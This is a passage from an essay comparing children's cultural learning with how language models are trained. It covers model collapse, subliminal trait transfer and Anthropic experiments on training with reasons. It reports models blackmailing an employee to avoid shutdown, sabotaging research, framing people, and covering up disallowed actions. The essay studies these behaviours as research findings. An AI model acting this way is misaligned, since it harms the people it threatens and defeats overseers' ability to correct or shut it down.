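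Nobody had written these answers down, so the models cannot have been passing them on. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system might one day find things out for itself, but thought that all existing ones were "very far from these human capacities". About a year later, that judgement no longer held for mathematics.

However, the discoveries do not show that learning from human data is enough, because such models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards any method that reaches the right answer, which is much closer to what Yiu and colleagues mean by finding out what is true. Their premise about training was a fair description of pretraining, but it does not cover this later stage. Reinforcement learning also has its own ratchet, since each success makes the steps that led to it more probable and the next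 round of attempts starts from a better position.

Outsiders cannot measure how much each stage contributed to the two results, because the companies do not release versions of their best models without the later training, but smaller experiments give some idea. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only to predict the moves in online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it played the moves it predicted were most likely, it played at a level of about 1500. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, and the rest are spread evenly over six different mistakes. The best move is then four times as common as any single mistake, so a model that always picks the most common move will play it. Imitating a crowd can therefore produce a better player than anyone in the crowd. But this fails wherever most people make the same mistake, and it can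 never produce a move that none of them would consider.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggested that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia disagreed, reporting that longer training led to solutions the original model did not reach in many tries. All of these models were small by the standards of 2026.

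Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a rare success is not yet a discovery. Suppose a model trained only on human text solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. The probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Somebody must still recognise the one correct answer to an open problem among hundreds of wrong ones. A short calculation is enough to check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but checking a new way of raising children or preparing a poisonous root could take decades. The evidence therefore supports the view that human data can supply ideas that go beyond what any one person wrote, and that a reliable check can turn them into discoveries. It is much less clear how well models would innovate where no quick check exists, as with many skills and most norms.

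### Models that learn from models

Models also pass knowledge to other models. Developers do this deliberately when they train one general model to match several specialist models, or when they use synthetic text in pretraining. Knowledge can be lost as it passes along a chain of models, as it can along a chain of people.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this model collapse and found that rare material disappears first.

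Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain custom, and each new model learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous one. The probability that none of them mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the custom is missing from the training text, later models have nothing to learn it from. A small, isolated population can lose a rare skill in the same way, as may have happened in Tasmania.

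The experiment replaced nearly all the human text at every step, which developers have no reason to do. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when each generation also received a tenth of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that adding synthetic text to the human text, instead of replacing it, can prevent collapse. Developers can also discard poor outputs, a form of selection that the original experiment lacked. A milder loss of variety is harder to rule out. Farrell and colleagues point out that models are less accurate about things that are rarer in their data. If people increasingly write with the help of models, even the human text may become more uniform.

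A chain of models can also pass on something nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. In another version, the researchers trained the teacher model to misbehave. Students trained on its numbers sometimes recommended crime or violence, although the researchers had also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

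The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. It also disappeared when the numbers were only in the student's prompt and not in its training data. So the lists do not seem to contain a coded message about owls that any reader could learn to interpret.

A short derivation explains why the shared origin matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical internal numbers, and the teacher's then change by a small amount a. On any given input, its output changes by about Ja, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each internal number. When the student trains to match the teacher's output, by reducing the squared difference, its own numbers move in the direction JᵀJa. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

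a · JᵀJa = |Ja|² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, so a small step of training never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This is true whatever the input is about, so training on numbers can also shift the student towards the other effects of the teacher's change, including its answers about animals. If the two models started out different, their internal numbers do not correspond and the argument does not apply.

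This is social learning, because the student changes in response to something another model produced, but it is about as far from cultural learning as social learning can get. A girl who copied out pages of her mother's telephone numbers would not come to share her mother's fondness for owls. To acquire it, she would have to notice what her mother looks at and enjoys, and she might decide that she prefers foxes. The student model does not need to represent what the teacher likes, and it has no chance to consider the preference and reject it. Developers cannot rely on reading the training data to catch such a trait. They would have to test the teacher before using its outputs, or choose a student that began as a different model.

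## Proposals for training machines the way children learn

The student model came to favour owls through training data that gave no reason to like them. Parents who want a child to share their values usually explain their reasons, do things with her and, as she grows up, let her argue back. Each of these practices has a counterpart in proposals for training machines. Researchers have trained models on explanations and on simulated conversations, and measured the effects. The proposals to raise machines as caregivers raise children, or to give them an infant's urge to connect with other minds, are so far only analogies.

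### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

If a father tells his daughter not to read her sister's diary, she learns a rule about that diary. If he adds that her sister should decide who knows her secrets, the girl can also work out what to do when she finds her sister's phone unlocked. Knowing the reason helps her in a new situation, just as it helps a cook who has only one day to prepare cassava.

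Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models in *Teaching Claude Why*, though they did not start from research on children. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional office scenarios. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

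The researchers used three such scenarios, which gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios that, like the tests, tempted the assistant to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted and fine-tuned the model on them. They then generated a second set of answers by giving the assistant an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception and operate openly within society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations.

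In a third kind of training, the assistant advised a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round someone's oversight. The assistant faced no temptation itself during this training, but it behaved better when it later faced dilemmas of its own, much as a girl might after talking over a friend's problem with her mother.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad acts in the three scenarios |
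|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Resisting them, with reasons (larger set) | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests. It also generalised better, and the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but in situations very different from those cases, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

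Reasons probably explain some of the difference, but the comparisons do not isolate their effect. The answers with reasons were also more likely than those without to name the bad option and refuse it, and these explicit refusals may have helped the model regardless of the reasons given. Training another model on answers that name the bad option and refuse it without explanation would help separate the two effects.

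The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before any training. Rewriting could have improved both the recommendations and the reasons for them, so this result does not separate their effects either.

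### Principles and stories

Children also pick up values from stories, in which a narrator can tell them what a character is thinking. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that models similarly pick up values from science fiction. They think that when later training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on how its pretraining text leads it to expect an AI to behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

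The researchers therefore generated documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and trained a model on these in the same way as on pretraining text. None of the stories targeted blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or keeping calm in an ordinary difficult conversation, and included its inner monologue. The best mixture of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

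The improvement also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round used exercises meant to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the stories. A harder test would reward the model for something that competes with its principles, such as passing a programming test by any means available. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

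### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people would want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

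Other evidence from the same year is more favourable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used in the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

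These findings are easier to reconcile when we consider how far each lesson had to generalize. A fix for deception that also works on a new test of deception has generalized only a little. Kutasov and colleagues showed that a lesson can sometimes generalize further, from giving advice to acting alone with access to someone's email. Lindsey was writing about everything models do in training and in use, including situations nobody had thought to test.

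The scores in *Teaching Claude Why* may also be somewhat inflated, because Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on the same three scenarios. If a teacher tries twenty lesson plans and keeps the one whose pupils do best on a particular exam, part of that plan's lead will be luck or a good fit to that exam. The broader audit is therefore a better guide, though it too covers a limited list of faults.

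A more serious worry is that a model might learn to give good reasons without acting on them. A boy may say that he shared his sweets because sharing is fair, when he did it because his grandmother was watching. The reasons in these experiments were written for a reader, and the training data contained no private reasoning. The model behaved badly less often after training, so more than its wording changed, but this does not show that the stated reasons now guide what it does. Checking this is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, which is one reason his team looks for the causes of misbehaviour inside the model.

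### Practising in a small social world

A document gives every reader the same explanation, whereas much of what a child learns comes from exchanges with someone who responds to her. The psychologist Jerome Bruner thought routines make these exchanges possible. In peekaboo, the adult can hide her face with a cloth or her hands, or wait longer before showing it, but the face always disappears and then comes back. Because the order never changes, the baby can learn when to expect the face and eventually take a turn herself.

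In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) drew on Bruner and Tomasello to build software that gives machines this kind of practice. They point out that most research on social agents has studied how groups of agents develop their own culture, whereas a child has to enter a culture that already exists. The software generates simple grid worlds in which an agent meets a partner and has to make sense of what the partner does.

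One exercise on pointing is based on an experiment in which an adult hides a toy in one of two boxes and then points to a box. Children of 14 months look there. According to Tomasello, they reason that the adult wants them to know something, which in this game must be where the toy is. An artificial agent could find the right box by a cruder rule, such as going wherever an arm points. That rule would fail if the partner were pointing at a box to have it moved out of the way. Kovač and colleagues therefore designed the worlds so that researchers can teach pointing in some settings and test it in others. Some other exercises repeat the experiment in which children, but not chimpanzees, benefited from having played their partner's role. Others give the agent help at first and then gradually withdraw it.

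The partners follow a script, which limits what an agent can learn from them. Kovač and colleagues argue that people differ from objects because they have moods, knowledge and intentions that change. A scripted partner has none of these. It never misunderstands the agent, loses interest or wants the toy for itself, so an agent can do well by treating it as a complicated object. Scripts make the exercises easy to control, and Kovač and colleagues present the software as only a first step. With a language model as the partner, the agent could at least encounter misunderstandings and requests for clarification.

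### Simulated conversations

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych used Tomasello's theory to design a training method and measured its effect. They wanted small models to reflect the values of different countries, because models tend to answer like people from rich Western countries. They based the method on imitative and instructed learning, and left collaborative learning for future work because it creates new culture.

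Two copies of a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, acted out everyday scenes set in five countries. A scene might take place in a teahouse in Suzhou instead of a bar in London, and each character had a private goal. A model then wrote down the intention behind every remark and whether it reflected a local expectation. For instance, one character wanted to show interest in Wang Lei's project while staying humble, as Chinese custom expects towards someone older or of higher status. The small models learned both to produce each character's side of the conversation, which Liu and colleagues compare to imitation, and to state the intentions, which they compare to instruction.

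The test used 44 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. A model received the demographic details of a real respondent and answered as that person. Liu and colleagues did this for 1,000 respondents from each country and counted how often the model's answer matched the person's. They also compared the overall spread of answers. If P(k) is the share of the model's answers that fall on option k of a question, and Q(k) is the share of people's answers, then:

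distance = Σ P(k) × log(P(k) / Q(k))

The sum runs over the options, and the distance is zero when the shares are identical. The table gives the average over all questions and countries for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Further training | Answers that matched the person's | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.60 |
| Mathematics problems | 32.9% | 0.59 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6% | 0.58 |
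| Intentions only | 31.2% | 0.60 |
| Social conversations only | 34.5% | 0.57 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 39.7% | 0.51 |

Training on the intentions alone had no effect, but adding them to the conversations increased the effect of the conversations by about five percentage points. This fits the idea that knowing why someone speaks humbly helps only a learner who has also seen how it is done. The combined training also included more exercises, which could explain some of the difference, although the mathematics results suggest that extra training of any kind does little.

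Even after the improvement, the model is still far from the survey. Suppose people split evenly between a question's two options. With natural logarithms, a model that picks the same option 98% of the time has a distance of 0.60, and one that picks it 95.5% of the time has a distance of 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B also improved the most of the seven models. Five others moved closer to the survey by smaller amounts, and Qwen2.5 7B moved very slightly away.

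A large model wrote the conversations, using social scientists' summaries of how national cultures differ. Nobody from China, Mexico or any other country took part, so the small models may have learned a stereotype that happens to predict survey answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using conversations between real people. The small models also trained on finished transcripts, so they were in the position of a child who overhears conversations but never joins them.

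The survey also measures what people think rather than what they require of one another. One of its questions is whether men make better political leaders than women. A model that matches a country's answers will agree that they do as often as people there do. That is useful for predicting opinions but a poor guide to how an assistant should treat a woman who asks for help with her election campaign.

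### Raising machines as caregivers raise children

A generation that copied its parents' values exactly would be badly prepared for a world that had changed. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik observes that caregivers have always had to bring up intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations discovered and valued. They also give children a protected place to experiment and come up with new goals for new circumstances. She suggests that people may one day have to care for intelligent machines in a similar way.

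Gopnik argues against the aim of the assistance game, which is for a machine to simply work out what people want and help them get it. People are often bad at recognising their own goals, and their goals conflict. Someone may want to write a column and still spend the morning scrolling through bad news. Gopnik also thinks that greater intelligence may inevitably bring greater autonomy, and she doubts that we should want machines that suppress their own goals to please us. She does not think a contract between equals is the right model either. A father who looks after a helpless baby extends his own interests to include hers, rather than trading favours with her.

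She wrote this when GPT-3 was impressive and fully autonomous robots seemed far off. Her question is more pressing now that agents can work alone for hours, but nobody has tested her answer, and she does not specify a training method. Developers could try a modest version in which a model argues against its principles in settings where nothing depends on the outcome, and people decide whether to change those principles. The instruction that worked best in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with temptations described a similar arrangement, in which an assistant would argue loudly against a rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Parents give a ten-year-old about that much freedom and expect to give much more by age twenty.

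The analogy is weakest at that last step. Parents can let go partly because a young adult with bad values is one person among billions and no more powerful than her neighbours, who can argue with her, refuse to work with her or call the police. A popular model runs in many copies at once, and if it revised its values badly, every copy would have the same fault. Parents also expect their children to take over from them eventually, which few people want from machines. Gopnik notes that, "at least, so far", changing values have mostly served the whole human community.

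### A drive to connect with other minds

Caregivers can only pass on values to a child who is interested in them. *Alignment is the solution, not the problem*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes that this interest comes first. It outlines Communicative Drive Theory, in which infants start out with a drive to align how they represent the world with how other people do. For example, a toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog soon finds that others don't understand her, and adopts categories that they share. Across a population, the ideas that last are simple and clear enough to pass between very different minds. The theory treats human intelligence as a product of this process and not of individual brains alone.

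Babies who get upset at a blank face seem to want contact long before they can learn a rule. Developers of language models work in the opposite order, adjusting a model to people only after pretraining. The theory implies that a machine should need to make itself understood from the start, but the abstract doesn't describe how to train such a machine or propose a test.

Even if such training worked, it might not produce a machine whose goals are good for people. In the talk, "alignment" means matching representations, whereas AI developers usually use the word for matching goals. A successful con artist, for example, understands very well how his victim sees the world but does not share the victim's goals. A drive to match other people's views could also make a model more sycophantic, since giving in is the quickest way to reach agreement.

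### What children bring that models lack

All of these proposals take one part of childhood and leave out the rest. The girl who hears her father's explanation about the diary already cares what he and her sister think of her, and she has depended on her family since birth. If she reads the diary anyway, she will have to face her sister. She can also point out that her father reads her messages, and he may have to change his rule or his own behaviour. A language model receives the explanation as text. It has no family relationships at stake and usually no chance to object. Without the rest of family life, the explanation may have little effect.

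The experiments with ethical advice are evidence against a sweeping version of this objection, since the training worked even though Claude had no sister. A method can also work without a counterpart in childhood. Models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning, for example, make far more attempts than any child could. By the same reasoning, a method's resemblance to good parenting is no reason to expect it to work. Research on children can suggest what to try, but training experiments have to show whether it helps on its own.

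One result suggests that a motive to adopt values may be one of the missing parts. After the training on constitution documents, models answered differently depending on whether a question was about what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Young children tend to take a lesson to be about how "we" do things, but these models seem to have learned, in part, how somebody called Claude does things. A model's description of its own beliefs is weak evidence about how it will act, and the models that knew the constitution best also tended to blackmail less. Still, it would be useful to know whether the two kinds of answer predict different behaviour.

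Copying childhood more completely would create new problems, because children learn bad norms the same way they learn good ones. Suppose an agent joins a sales team whose members never mention a product's defects and shun anyone who does. An agent good at learning local rules from sanctions will learn to keep quiet. If it also knows why customers need to hear about defects, it has grounds to object.

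Reasons can also lead a learner to act badly. The models that blackmailed Kyle often gave reasons for it. One called the plan "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because its main task was to serve American interests, which it could not do after a shutdown. A model with more freedom to revise its values would have more opportunities to justify similar actions to itself.

It also would not always find out that it had been wrong. Someone who decides that a small deception is acceptable may see no bad effects for years, like a cook who skips a step that protects against a slow poison. Developers could therefore allow revision first where mistakes show quickly and people can undo them, such as in how bluntly a model criticises a draft. They have much less reason to allow it on whether a model may deceive people or resist a shutdown. Parents similarly let a child choose her own clothes years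 before they let her decide whether to wear a seat belt.
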